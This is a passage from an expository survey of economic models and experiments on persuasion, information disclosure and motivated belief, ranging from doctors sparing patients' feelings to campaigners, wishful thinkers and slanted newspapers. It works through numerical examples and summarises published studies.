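The first term is the pleasure of hoping for the better operation and the second is her dislike of certainty. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, she gets 0.5 if she stays ignorant, 0.75 if she hears good news and −0.25 if she hears bad news. The two kinds of news average 0.25, so she would prefer a doctor who always kept quiet. But a doctor with good news tells her, because that raises her from 0.5 to 0.75. She knows he would, so she takes his silence as bad news, and in equilibrium both kinds of patient learn everything. This is unravelling again, but here the doctor's kindness causes it, and it hurts the patient he is trying to protect. In this formula, he shares good news if *a* is more than half of *b*. If her dislike of certainty is stronger than that, he would keep even good news to himself, and he can stay silent in equilibrium.

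A caring adviser can also do harm when telling the full truth would be best. *Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) models a doctor who can recommend a treatment but can't prove the diagnosis. The patient's hopes and fears are exactly proportional to her expected health, so the best rule is to give the medically correct advice.

Suppose a cancer patient's prospects are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Aggressive treatment is right above 0.5 and palliative care is right below it, and the wrong choice harms her by the distance between her prospects and 0.5. Feelings make up a quarter of her welfare. For a patient at 0.45, recommending aggressive treatment does little harm and gives her hope, so the doctor recommends it. Kőszegi's equilibrium condition implies that he recommends it to everybody above 0.34. Patients understand this, so either recommendation is worse news than it would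 be from a frank doctor. Average prospects are 0.67 instead of 0.75 among patients advised to have aggressive treatment, and 0.17 instead of 0.25 among those sent to palliative care. About one patient in six gets the wrong treatment. Kőszegi shows that the more weight feelings have, the worse the advice gets.

The same logic applies to a Receiver whose identity payoff is proportional to her belief. A friend who hates to disappoint her slants what he tells her toward what she wants to believe, she discounts it, and on average she gets no more comfort and learns less. Kőszegi suggests that professional norms can help by fixing in advance what an adviser says in each situation, though they work badly where people need the adviser's judgment. When the adviser can prove what he knows but might know nothing, Kőszegi finds that he may disclose good news and hide mediocre news, but disclose very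 bad news because she has to act on it.

The adviser may also keep quiet to protect himself. In Gehle and von Siemens (2024), *Social Preferences, Trust, and Communication when the Truth Hurts*, a listener who hears a painful truth may conclude that the speaker is selfish and stop trusting him. Kind and selfish speakers can then both keep quiet, even if the truth would hurt only a little and would help the listener decide. This pressure is probably stronger inside a loyal group, because bad news about the group can make the speaker look disloyal as well as unkind.

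### Whose good, and who decides?

One objection is that this is paternalism. Barigozzi and Levaggi recall that health economists once assumed patients couldn't process medical information, so the doctor decided and the patient had no use for the facts. Lipnowski and Mathevet's adviser is more respectful because he maximises the Receiver's own payoff, she knows his rule, and she would choose the same rule if he asked her beforehand.

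But the adviser has to know what the receiver would choose. Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2011), in *The supply of information in an emotional setting*, cite evidence that doctors often misjudge how much their patients want to know. In their model the doctor has to guess, and the patient ignores his recommendation if he misreads her preferences. Asking her in advance would be better.

Asking people whether they want the truth doesn't settle whether to announce it publicly, because they may disagree. If two people have a prior of 0.5 and the dissonance payoff, one with *k* = 0.2 and the other with *k* = 0.8, the truth makes the first better off by 0.15 and the second worse off by 0.15. *Persuasion and Welfare* (2021) shows that some disclosure can benefit every type of person only if an adviser would want to disclose something whatever weight he gave each type. For a couple expecting a child,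 Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest that the doctor privately tell the parent who is less averse to knowing, and let that parent decide what to pass on. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that this works when there are only two possible facts, such as boy or girl, but it can fail when there are more.

An adviser who refuses to choose a disclosure rule still influences the receiver. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) points out that doctors' disclosure habits affect patients' decisions every day, even if nobody designed those habits. A doctor who reads out every result is also following a rule, and some patients respond by staying away.

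Comfortable errors can also harm other people, which I think is a more serious objection than paternalism.

In Lipnowski and Mathevet's example, a politician makes a decision about a war. If looking like a flip-flopper is bad enough for her, her best choice is to seek no intelligence, and soldiers and civilians bear the consequences.

Voters pose the same problem on a smaller scale. In the earlier climate example, a mistaken vote cost the voter one cent on average. If 100 million other people stand to lose as much from the wrong policy as she does, the same vote costs them $1 million on average. An adviser who counts only her welfare has the most reason to keep quiet on collective questions, because her own stake in being right is so small, but her errors on these questions also do the most damage to others. If her errors harm other people *H* times as much as they harm her, the dissonance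 cutoff rises from 1/2 to (1 + *H*)/2, and with an *H* in the millions the adviser should tell her the truth.

Whether payoffs from beliefs should count as welfare is also debatable. Some are unattractive, such as the displeasure Hebbar and Langbort's readers feel at thinking well of a rival politician. Others exist only because the rest of the group is misinformed. If dissent hurts the receiver because her friends all believe something false, telling the whole group the truth could change its position and end the hurt. An adviser who spares each member the truth separately keeps the hurt in place.

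Even an adviser who wants to count these payoffs will struggle to measure them. Caplin and Leahy argue that economists' usual method, inferring what people value from what they choose, can't determine how much to tell them. In Kőszegi's model, two patients who put different weights on their feelings make identical choices when they decide alone, because the treatment with the best expected outcome also gives them the most hope. Their choices therefore don't reveal how gently an adviser should treat them.

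If the adviser leaves belief payoffs out of the Receiver's welfare, Blackwell's theorem applies again and he should tell her everything, provided that she listens. He may still have to consider her feelings so that she does. Kőszegi notes that even doctors who care only about physical health have to consider fear, because it affects sleep and whether patients follow advice. Similarly, a loyal Receiver can refuse a free report that threatens a belief she values, so an adviser who knows this may have to start with the part she is willing to hear.

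## How does a persuader with an agenda treat friendly and hostile audiences?

A campaigner, a broker or a public health agency usually wants the Receiver to take a particular action, whereas the adviser who cared about her had to weigh her comfort against the accuracy of her beliefs. If a Sender who wants a particular action commits to a reporting rule, he gains by telling a friendly audience little but has to tell a hostile audience more.

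### One policy, two audiences

The numbers in Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example can also describe a campaign. A policy works with probability 0.3. A campaigner wants people to sign a petition for it, and each person signs if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of working. He designs a study and must publish its result honestly. Half of his audience supports the party that proposed the policy, and loyalty multiplies their odds that it works by 3. The other half supports the rival party, and loyalty divides their odds by 3.

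A friendly Receiver signs as soon as the Bayesian odds that the policy works reach 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. The prior of 0.3 is above that, so the campaigner tells her nothing and she always signs. A hostile Receiver needs odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The campaigner's best study reports success for every policy that works and for one in seven of those that don't. Out of 100 policies, 30 that work and 10 that fail get a good report, so she signs 40% of the time. An impartial Receiver would sign 60% of the time.

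The hostile Receiver's bias helps her decide correctly. She backs all 30 policies that work and rejects 60 of the 70 that fail, so she is right 90 times in 100. An impartial Receiver facing the same campaigner is right 70 times, and a friendly one 30 times. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) similarly found that a customer biased against a product can do better than an unbiased one when a firm is trying to sell it to her.

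With an odds factor of *k*, the campaigner succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 + *k*), up to a maximum of 1. This never falls below 0.3, because even the most hostile Receivers sign when they see proof. If loyalty instead lowers beliefs by a fixed amount, a Receiver whose belief drops by more than 0.5 won't sign even when she sees proof. With a factor of 1.25 for friendly Receivers, close to the estimate from Thaler's experiments, and its inverse, 0.8, for hostile ones, the campaigner wins 67.5% of friendly Receivers and 54% of hostile ones.

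### Public reports and private messages

If both groups read the same report, the campaigner can't give each its own rule. His best public study returns a strong result 10% of the time, which raises the Bayesian probability that the policy works to 0.75, and a weak one 90% of the time, which lowers it to 0.25. Both groups sign after a strong result, but only the friendly group signs after a weak one. The table compares this rule with the alternatives, counting a Receiver as right if she signs for a policy that works or refuses one that doesn't.

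| Reporting rule | Friendly group signs | Hostile group signs | Average | Friendly group is right | Hostile group is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate private messages | 100% | 40% | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Best public study | 100% | 10% | 55% | 30% | 75% |
| No information | 100% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Public study aimed at the hostile group | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Full truth | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

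Private messages get 70% of the audience to sign, compared with 55% for the best public study, but this advantage depends on secrecy. If the hostile group's report leaks to friendly Receivers, they learn 60% of the time that the policy doesn't work, and the share of them who sign falls from 100% to 40%.

A ban on private messages would reduce the campaigner's support, but with these numbers it wouldn't help the audience. The friendly group would be no better informed, and the hostile group would be right 75% of the time instead of 90%. The ban does help when loyalty is milder, with an odds factor below 2. The campaigner's best public study is then the same one the hostile group would get privately, and the friendly group learns from it too. With a factor of 1.25, friendly Receivers are right about 76% of the time after a public study and 62.5% of the time after a private one.

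The best public study also depends heavily on the campaigner's promise to publish everything. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a Sender who commits to one public test but can then run more in private and publish only the results he likes, as some drug companies have done with trials after a drug's approval. The paper calls a belief credible if the Sender could not gain by proving any state the belief still allows. If his ideal rule leaves the Receiver with a belief that isn't credible, and she is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests he can run, then in some cases no equilibrium gives him his full payoff.

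Their Receivers are impartial, but their credibility test also applies here. After the weak result, only the friendly group signs, and a campaigner who could prove that the policy works would win over the hostile group as well. Friendly Receivers may therefore take the absence of proof as bad news, and because they are only just willing to sign, even slight suspicion stops them. The private rules don't have this problem, because a Receiver who signs is already doing all that the campaigner wants.

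### Loyalty or a different prior

Because an odds factor acts like a different prior, the friendly group behaves like impartial people with a prior of 0.56, and the hostile group like impartial people with a prior of 0.125. The campaigner therefore doesn't need to know whether his audience is loyal or started with a different opinion. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, prove that when a Bayesian Sender and Receiver openly disagree about the prior, the Sender can work out the Receiver's posterior from his own, whichever study produced them.

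People with different priors also expect different results from the same study. The campaigner expects the study for the hostile group to return a good result 40% of the time, while someone with a prior of 0.125 expects one only 25% of the time.

Silence is not always the best treatment for a friendly audience. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit she expects. She is the more optimistic of the two:

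| Benefit | Politician's probability | Bureaucrat's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If the persuader says nothing, the listener's effort is 1.7. If he arranges for her to learn the exact benefit, he expects her effort to fall to 1.1. His best study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5, but he thinks that has only a 10% chance. If it isn't, she knows the benefit is either 1 or 2, considers 2 five times as likely, and raises her effort to 1.83. Overall, he expects her effort to average 1.8. The study raises the effort he expects because it groups 1, the benefit he considers most likely, with 2, the one she considers most likely.

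Alonso and Câmara prove that, for almost every pair of priors, some study benefits the Sender if there are at least three states, the Receiver's action equals her expectation of the state, and the Sender always cares about small changes in that action. This result does not apply to the petition, which has only two states and a yes-or-no decision.

De Clippel and Zhang extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a much wider class of biases. It applies whenever the Receiver's belief depends only on the prior and the Bayesian posterior. The Sender works out what the Receiver will do at each Bayesian posterior, given her bias, and then chooses the spread of posteriors around the prior that suits him best. The odds factor, the fixed shift and different priors all fit this description. A Receiver who counts repeated evidence twice does not fit, because her belief also depends on the number of repetitions.

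They also show that saying nothing can have a different effect from issuing an empty report. Suppose the friendly Receivers give the policy a probability of 0.3 and their loyalty affects them only when they interpret news. If the persuader says nothing, their belief stays at 0.3 and they don't sign. If the persuader issues a report with no information in it, their loyalty affects how they interpret it, their belief rises to 0.56, and they sign.

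Repeated reports can have a larger effect. If loyalty multiplies the odds by 1.25 each time a friendly Receiver interprets a report, four empty reports raise her belief from 0.3 to just over 0.5. People are unlikely to respond to reports with nothing in them, but the calculation shows why a steady stream of weak good news could help a campaigner more than one study. Azrieli and Das (2025) find in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that releasing information in stages never helps a Sender with a Bayesian Receiver, but does help him in several standard settings if her updating is biased.

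No audience is friendly to every persuader. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, for a large class of biases, no bias makes a Receiver better for every Sender than another bias or Bayes' rule would. The people who are easiest to recruit for the petition supporting the policy would be the hardest to recruit for one against it.

### Receivers who hope for a good outcome

In Augias and Barreto's model, a wishful thinker overestimates the chance that the action she plans to take will have a high payoff, and a larger ρ makes it easier for her to distort her beliefs this way. They prove that she behaves exactly like a Bayesian whose payoff is exp(ρ*u*) instead of *u*. The exponential function magnifies high payoffs more than low ones, so she acts as if she liked risk more than she does.

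Suppose an investment gains 1 or loses 1, and refusing it is worth 0. A Bayesian invests if the chance of a gain is at least 0.5. With ρ = 1.1, a wishful investor needs a chance of only 0.25, the same as the friendly group in the petition example. A broker with a flat fee therefore has no reason to tell a wishful client anything if her prior is 0.3. Augias and Barreto prove that such a broker always finds a wishful investor easier to persuade than a Bayesian one.

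A wishful person "favours" an action if she takes it at more Bayesian posteriors than an impartial person would. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and each action is right in one state. A wishful person always favours an action that has both the highest possible payoff and the larger gap between its payoffs in the two states. If one action has the highest payoff and the other has the larger gap, a mildly wishful person favours the one with the larger gap, and a strongly wishful person favours the one with the highest payoff.

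Both features work against preventive medicine. In their health example, a person's risk of catching a disease is either 10% or 90%, and she doesn't know which. Illness costs her 2, and a treatment that costs 0.5 cuts the risk by 80%. Her expected payoffs are:

| | Risk is low | Risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | −0.20 | −1.80 |
| Treatment | −0.54 | −0.86 |

A Bayesian takes the treatment if the probability of high risk is at least 0.34/1.28, or about 0.27. With ρ = 2, the wishful patient compares the average of exp(2*u*) with and without treatment. Without treatment, exp(2*u*) is 0.670 if the risk is low and 0.027 if it is high. With treatment, it is 0.340 if the risk is low and 0.179 if it is high. The averages are equal when the probability of high risk is 0.69.

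If the prior probability of high risk is 0.3, a Bayesian patient takes the treatment without further information, but a health agency can persuade a wishful patient at most 44% of the time. The wishful patient accepts treatment only when the evidence puts the probability of high risk above 0.69. Just below that threshold, she avoids treatment and believes the probability is only about 8%. Just above it, she accepts treatment and her belief jumps to about 53%, because treatment makes the truth less frightening and she has less need to deny it.

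If the treatment were fully effective, accepting it would remove her reason to distort her beliefs. Her threshold would fall to 0.47, and the agency could persuade her 64% of the time. Augias and Barreto add that someone who doubts that a treatment works will also be more inclined to deny the risk. They use the model to explain evidence that information campaigns often fail to increase preventive care, not to test it.

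If identity were the motive, the sign and size of the distortion could be different. A group that opposes a vaccine might deny the danger of the disease, while one that has made vaccination part of its identity might exaggerate it. The identity payoff from a belief also doesn't depend on whether a patient takes the treatment, so her belief wouldn't jump when she changed her mind about taking it. Making the treatment cheaper or better would change her decision without changing her loyalty to the group.

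### One message, many voters

Augias and Barreto also consider a politician who needs a majority for a proposal. Every voter wants to pass a good proposal and reject a bad one, but some care more about passing good ones and others about blocking bad ones. Wishful thinking pushes those who vote for the proposal towards believing it is good and those who vote against it towards believing it is bad. The politician needs the median voter, so he designs his message to make her just willing to vote yes. If preferences are spread evenly around hers, this message also divides the electorate's beliefs as much as possible.

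In their example with three voters, ρ is 2 and the median voter gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake. After the successful message, a Bayesian would believe that the proposal is good with probability 0.5, while the three voters believe it with probabilities of about 0.18, 0.73 and 0.82.

The polarisation result applies only to the successful message. With a prior of 0.3 and no message from the politician, the three voters would hold beliefs of 0.09, 0.14 and 0.66, a range of 0.57. His message widens the range to 0.64 in the 60% of cases where the proposal passes. In the other 40%, he proves that the proposal is bad, and everybody agrees. The average range is therefore 0.38, less than if he had said nothing.

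The example also shows how hope and loyalty can lead to different beliefs. In the model, each voter's hopes follow her own ballot, as though it decided the outcome. But someone who votes no and loses will have to live with the policy, so if she cared about her future payoff, she should start hoping that it is good. A partisan who opposed it because the other side proposed it has no such reason to change her mind. Lasting disagreement after a defeat is therefore better explained by an identity payoff than by wishful thinking.

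### When a biased Sender prefers the whole truth

The campaigner withholds information because a signature is all or nothing. If the Receiver can respond by degrees, even a Sender with an agenda may prefer full disclosure. Catonini and Stepanov (2023), in *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure*, give a condition that involves only the two players' payoffs. Write *V* for the Sender's payoff and *U* for the Receiver's, where both depend on the state and on her action *a*. Her payoff must have a single peak in *a*, with a curve that bends downward everywhere. The ratio that matters is

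*V*ₐ/(−*U*ₐₐ).

The ratio's numerator is how much the Sender gains from a slightly higher action. Its denominator is how quickly the Receiver's gain from raising the action shrinks as she raises it, so a small denominator means she will raise it a long way before she is satisfied. Full disclosure is best for the Sender if the ratio at any action she wants to raise is at least as high as the ratio at any lower action she wants to reduce in another state. He then gains at least as much from news that raises her action as he loses from news that lowers it.

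In Crawford and Sobel's model, the ratio is θ − *a* + *b*, where θ is the state, *a* is the Receiver's action and *b* is the Sender's bias. The ratio is above *b* when the Receiver would want a higher action (θ > *a*) and below *b* when she would want a lower one, so the condition holds for any bias. A Sender who could commit would therefore commit to revealing θ fully.

Applying the condition to loyal Receivers goes beyond the paper. An odds factor of 3 has the same effect on a Receiver's answer as tripling her loss from error when the claim is true. Suppose the campaigner wants her to state as high a probability as possible, and her loss is the square of her error. For a friendly Receiver, the ratio is 1/6 if the policy works, when she wants to raise her answer, and 1/2 if it doesn't, when she wants to lower it. The condition fails, and silence is the campaigner's best choice. She states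 0.56 if he says nothing, but an average of 0.3 if he reveals the truth.

For a hostile Receiver the ratio is 3/2 if the policy works and 1/2 if it doesn't, so full disclosure is best. Silence leaves her belief at 0.125, while full disclosure again brings the average to 0.3. A campaigner who gains from any increase in belief therefore discloses everything to hostile Receivers and stays silent with friendly ones.

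### When the Sender doesn't know his audience

So far, the campaigner has known exactly how each group distorts its beliefs. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) assumes instead that he doesn't know the Receiver's prior, so he judges each reporting rule by the prior that would be worst for him. He hedges, but still needs only two messages. In *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2022), the Sender knows only that the Receiver behaves roughly like a Bayesian. The further she may depart from Bayes' rule, the less he tells her, which hurts her a lot. A Receiver with a hostile bias can get more information if the Sender understands the bias, but may get less if he can't predict it.

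A persuader can also prepare by practising on different kinds of Receiver. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tested this with language models, using evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They instructed some Receiver models to update as Bayesians and others to follow biased rules, including motivated reasoning. Small persuader models trained against this mixture moved beliefs 2.5–12% further than those trained only against Bayesians. The Receivers were language models, so the gain may not carry over to human audiences.

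### Persuading people who protect their beliefs

In the models so far, people bend the evidence after they hear it. In Hagmann and Loewenstein (2018), in *Persuasion with Motivated Beliefs*, the Receiver decides how far to lower her guard before the Sender makes his argument. She is most defensive when the belief matters to her and she expects an expert who disagrees. Her defences, *D*, lie between 0 and 1, and her new belief is

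(1 − *D*) × the Bayesian posterior + *D* × her prior.

With a prior of 0.3 and *D* = 0.5, a Receiver signs only if the Bayesian posterior is at least 0.7, so the campaigner's best study persuades her 43% of the time. If he could reduce *D* to 0.25, a posterior of 0.57 would be enough and he would succeed 53% of the time. Above a *D* of about 0.71, even proof would not persuade her. The campaigner may therefore do better with a less forceful argument if it makes her less defensive.

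Hagmann and Loewenstein tested this on 606 Receivers from Mechanical Turk, who could earn up to $1 for accurate estimates of facts related to political disputes. One question was what share of women who have had an abortion regret it. Participants who strongly agreed that abortion should always be legal gave estimates about 20 points lower than those who strongly disagreed.

Another 402 people wrote arguments for a higher or lower estimate, and 319 judges rated them. Hagmann and Loewenstein used ten of these arguments and, where possible, assigned Receivers to a topic they felt strongly about. Some Receivers saw only the argument. Others first read a statement in which the writer admitted not being completely convinced and said that other estimates were understandable. A third group first read a short story, meant to build rapport, about someone doing something nice for the writer. The table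 shows how many points Receivers moved their estimates in the direction of the argument.

| | Argument only | After an admission of doubt | After a personal story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong views on the topic | 13.0 | 17.6 | 14.1 |
| Weaker views on the topic | 19.5 | 12.3 | 13.7 |

Among people with strong views, admitting doubt increased persuasion by nearly 5 points (*p* = 0.025). Among the others, it seems to have reduced persuasion by about 7 points, though this estimate is much less precise. A reduction would make sense if they trusted a less certain speaker less. The personal story made no significant difference. Only 7% of all Receivers moved away from the argument.

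Hagmann and Loewenstein compared people with strong and weaker views, but their main analysis doesn't separate arguments that threatened a Receiver's side from arguments that suited it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hostile audiences respond best to doubt. The statement of doubt also included assurances that the writer had thought carefully and that the argument would help someone make a good decision. Receivers may have responded to the reassurance or the courtesy instead of the uncertainty.

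Writing an argument also changed some persuaders' own views. Those whose arguments scored 0.9 out of 1 for persuasiveness moved their estimates about 2.4 points towards the position they had argued for. Those whose arguments scored 0.1 moved about 2.3 points away from it, perhaps because they noticed how little they had found to say.

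## Does competition push senders toward the truth or toward the audience's wishes?

Unlike the campaigner with the petition, newspapers and candidates have rivals, so people who dislike what one of them says can turn to another. This competition should push Senders towards the truth if audiences want only accurate information, but if they also want agreement, the Sender who agrees with them most may win.

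### Newspapers that please their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, study newspapers that slant stories by leaving things out. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Two newspapers can slant this news in opposite directions without printing anything false. One reports that unemployment has reached 6.3%, quotes an economist who blames the government and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other reports a rise of just 0.2 points and quotes a strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares.

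In the model, the facts are a number, and so is the reader's bias, which is what she already believes and would like to see confirmed. She loses *c* times the squared distance between the report and the facts, because it takes effort to see through slanted news. She also loses *f* times the squared distance between the report and her bias. Here *c* is her accuracy weight and *f* her confirmation weight. The report she likes best is

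(*c* × facts + *f* × bias)/(*c* + *f*).

Suppose the facts are 10, her bias is 2, *c* is 1 and *f* is 3. Her favourite report is (10 + 6)/4 = 4. It gives her a loss of 48, with 36 from the slant and 12 from the remaining disagreement. Her loss would be 192 if the report told the truth and 64 if it repeated her bias.

A reader who knows the formula can use it to work out the facts from the report, a step that Mullainathan and Shleifer don't take. The facts equal the report plus *f*/*c* times the gap between the report and her bias, which here is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. She can therefore enjoy an agreeable newspaper and still know the truth, while a reader who takes the report literally believes 4. This works because her displeasure depends on what the newspaper prints. If it depended on her own belief, as in most of the earlier models, working out the facts would bring it back.

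### A second newspaper

If every reader has the same bias, a single newspaper prints the slanted report and charges as much as readers will pay. If a second one enters, both print the same slanted report and competition drives the price to zero. Neither gains by switching to the truth, because with these weights the truth lowers a reader's utility by four times as much as the best slant does, whatever the facts are. She would ignore an honest paper even if it were free. Mullainathan and Shleifer think this outcome is most likely with news about crime or foreign countries, where readers tend to share the same prejudices. If readers cared only about accuracy, all the papers would print the truth, and competition would again affect only the price.

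Now suppose readers' biases range evenly from −2 to 2. A single newspaper that wants to keep all of them slants towards 0, the middle of the range. Two rivals slant towards −3 and 3, which are 1.5 times as far from the middle as the most extreme readers. If the truth is 1, the single newspaper reports 0.25, while the rivals report −2 and 2.5, both further from the truth.

Competing newspapers set their targets far apart because readers in the middle are then less likely to switch over a small difference in price, so both papers can charge more. If the paper on the left moved its target from −3 to −2, its share of readers would rise from 50% to about 54%, but its price would fall by about 10%, and it would earn about 2% less. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that a single owner of both papers would not set targets beyond its most extreme readers, because it would have no price war to avoid.

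In Hebbar and Langbort's example of collapse, separate outlets would have served both groups better, but the outlet in that example aims for its readers to be right. The newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model seek revenue, and when readers can choose between them, they earn more if they slant their coverage in more different directions.

### Reading both papers

A reader of both newspapers can learn much more than a reader of only one. A newspaper slants its coverage upwards by omitting some unfavourable facts and downwards by omitting some favourable ones. Each prints what the other leaves out, so a reader who compares them sees everything. Mullainathan and Shleifer cite the coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. The left-wing press looked for excuses and the right-wing press for evidence of guilt, so anyone who followed both could get a fairly complete picture.

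Reading both papers corrects for slant only if they slant in opposite directions. In the example with targets of −3 and 3, if the facts are 10, the papers report 0.25 and 4.75. Both have dropped favourable facts, and everything in the first paper is also in the second, so a literal reader of both believes 4.75. Two papers that serve readers with the same bias leave out the same things, so reading both adds nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers contribute more to accuracy than competition does.

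The weak point is that few loyal readers would want to read both newspapers. If the facts are 1, a reader with a bias of 2 loses 3 by reading the newspaper that suits her and 57 by reading the other, not counting the price of either. Mullainathan and Shleifer call someone who reads both a "conscientious reader" and describe her as hypothetical. The newspapers also don't adjust to such readers, who are too small a part of their market.

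### Slant from readers who want the truth

Newspapers may slant their reports even if no reader wants them to. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2005), readers care only about accuracy but don't know how accurate each outlet is. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a sensible reader will think less of the newspaper. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to withhold surprising news, even when it believes the news is true.

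Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a war is going well. An outlet is equally likely to be excellent, which means it always learns the truth and reports it, or ordinary, which means it is right 90% of the time and wrong otherwise. If ordinary outlets honestly reported what they believed, they would report success 74% of the time, compared with 80% for excellent ones. The reader would then give the outlet a 52% chance of being excellent after a report of success, but only 43% after a report of failure. An ordinary outlet that believed the war was going badly would therefore improve its reputation by reporting success.

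If readers can never check, Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula implies that ordinary outlets report about 23% of their bad news as success. They then report success 80% of the time, just as excellent outlets do, so readers can no longer tell from the reports which outlets are excellent. A reader who relies on an ordinary outlet expects to be right 88% of the time instead of 90%. The outlet also loses, because its reports are worth less to her, so both would prefer a rule that forced it to be honest.

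The temptation to slant shrinks if readers sometimes find out what happened, because a false report then exposes the outlet as ordinary. In this example, if the outlet started with no opinion about the war and its profits rise in proportion to its reputation, it stays honest as long as readers learn the truth at least 17% of the time. (This threshold is a further calculation from Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.) They therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and a lot in reports on foreign wars or the effects of tax policy.

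Competing outlets can deter false reports. When one outlet breaks a story and the others later learn the truth, they report it honestly to protect their own reputations, so the first outlet risks being exposed if its report is false. In the example, follow-up reports that reached about one reader in six would be enough to deter a false first report. This effect disappears if one company owns all the outlets and they share its reputation, because they then confirm the first report whether or not it was true.

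When readers disagree with each other, the model has several equilibria. Suppose half the readers give the war a 0.8 chance of going well and the other half give it 0.2. If each group reads its own outlet and readers seldom learn the truth, each outlet slants towards its group. If both groups divide evenly between the two outlets, both outlets are honest, because any report that raises an outlet's reputation with one half of its readers lowers it equally with the other half. A mixed audience disciplined Farrell and Gibbons's politician in much the same way. In another equilibrium, everyone reads one honest outlet and nobody reads the other, which is dishonest.

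The two models have opposite implications for whether a new outlet will improve the news. When Mullainathan and Shleifer were writing, some people proposed broadcasting more Western news in the Arab world to correct false beliefs there. Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that the broadcasts would attract viewers who were already sympathetic, and that Al Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a new independent outlet makes viewers more likely to catch a false report, as long as they watch the outlet or hear what it found.

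### Which motive do readers have?

Ordinary survey data fit both accounts. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. Audiences may trust sources that share their views because they like agreement, or because a source that contradicts their sincere beliefs looks unreliable.

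Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for evidence in cases where audiences have strong wishes but quickly learn the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect local newspapers to support local teams. But from 1994 to 2000, the sports editors of the *New York Times* picked one New York football team, the Giants, to win more often than the betting odds implied, and the other, the Jets, less often. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that television news before the 2000 US election treated Bush and Gore more equally in markets with more competition. Both findings fit their model, but neither is decisive. A paper can flatter a team in its game reports and still predict its defeat, and television markets with more competition may also differ in other respects, such as how politically mixed their viewers are.

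Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, ran two experiments in which wanting accurate news and wanting news that confirms one's beliefs predict different choices. In late 2021 they recruited about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Biden or Trump. In one experiment, participants learned that the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, had estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and cost 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* had printed one article with both figures and another with only the job losses. Chopra and colleagues told each participant about one of these articles, chosen at random, and then offered a free weekly newsletter of the newspaper's top articles on economic policy. The other experiment used a Republican health plan, and its one-sided article left out the figure that favoured Republicans.

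A one-sided article should put off both parties if readers care only about accuracy, and attract the side it favours if they care only about confirmation. The table shows how the one-sided article changed participants' opinion of the newsletter's accuracy and the share who signed up, compared with the article that gave both figures. Between 16% and 19% signed up after reading the article with both figures.

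| Participants | Slant of the article | Perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | Right | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden voters | Left | −0.72 | −2.6 |
| Trump voters | Left | −0.54 | −5.2 |
| Trump voters | Right | −0.17 | +0.5 |

Only unfriendly slant caused a statistically significant drop in sign-ups. But Trump voters also thought that right-wing slant did little harm to accuracy, which is consistent with Gentzkow and Shapiro's account, so the sign-up pattern doesn't by itself prove that they wanted their beliefs confirmed.

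A rough calculation from the table helps to separate the motives. If sign-ups depended only on perceived accuracy and fell in proportion to the drop in it, Biden voters' reaction to the unfriendly slant implies that their sign-ups should have fallen by about 6.9 points after the friendly slant. They fell by only 2.6. The same calculation for Trump voters predicts a fall of 1.6 points, and their actual change of +0.5 is well within the margin of error. The evidence that people want confirmation as well as accuracy therefore comes mainly from Biden voters.

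Chopra and colleagues' own statistical model leads to a similar conclusion. It estimates the weight people give to a one-standard-deviation change in accuracy and in confirmation. In the full sample, accuracy gets 41% of the total weight, which is not significantly different from half. For Trump voters alone, the estimate of the confirmation motive is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

These weights are in different units from Thaler's, so they can't be compared directly with his finding that a typical partisan weighted identity less than a tenth as much as accuracy. But the two results are compatible, because someone may judge a single message fairly well and still prefer a newsletter that sends her mostly agreeable ones. A selective source also saves her from deciding what to do with unwelcome facts.

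Some participants may have had an honest reason to prefer friendly slant. Someone who cares much more about poverty than about jobs might want a paper that picks out news about poverty. When Chopra and colleagues asked people to explain their choices in their own words, few gave reasons of this kind, though people don't always know or admit their motives. The experiments didn't vary the number of competing outlets, so they are evidence of what readers want but not of how competition would change what newspapers print.

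An earlier experiment suggests that accuracy alone may be hard to sell. In *Do people demand fact-checked news?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2022) offered Democrats a newsletter with stories from a source that shared their politics. Fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but hardly changed overall demand, and it reduced demand among Democrats with strong ideological views.

### Voters who would rather not know

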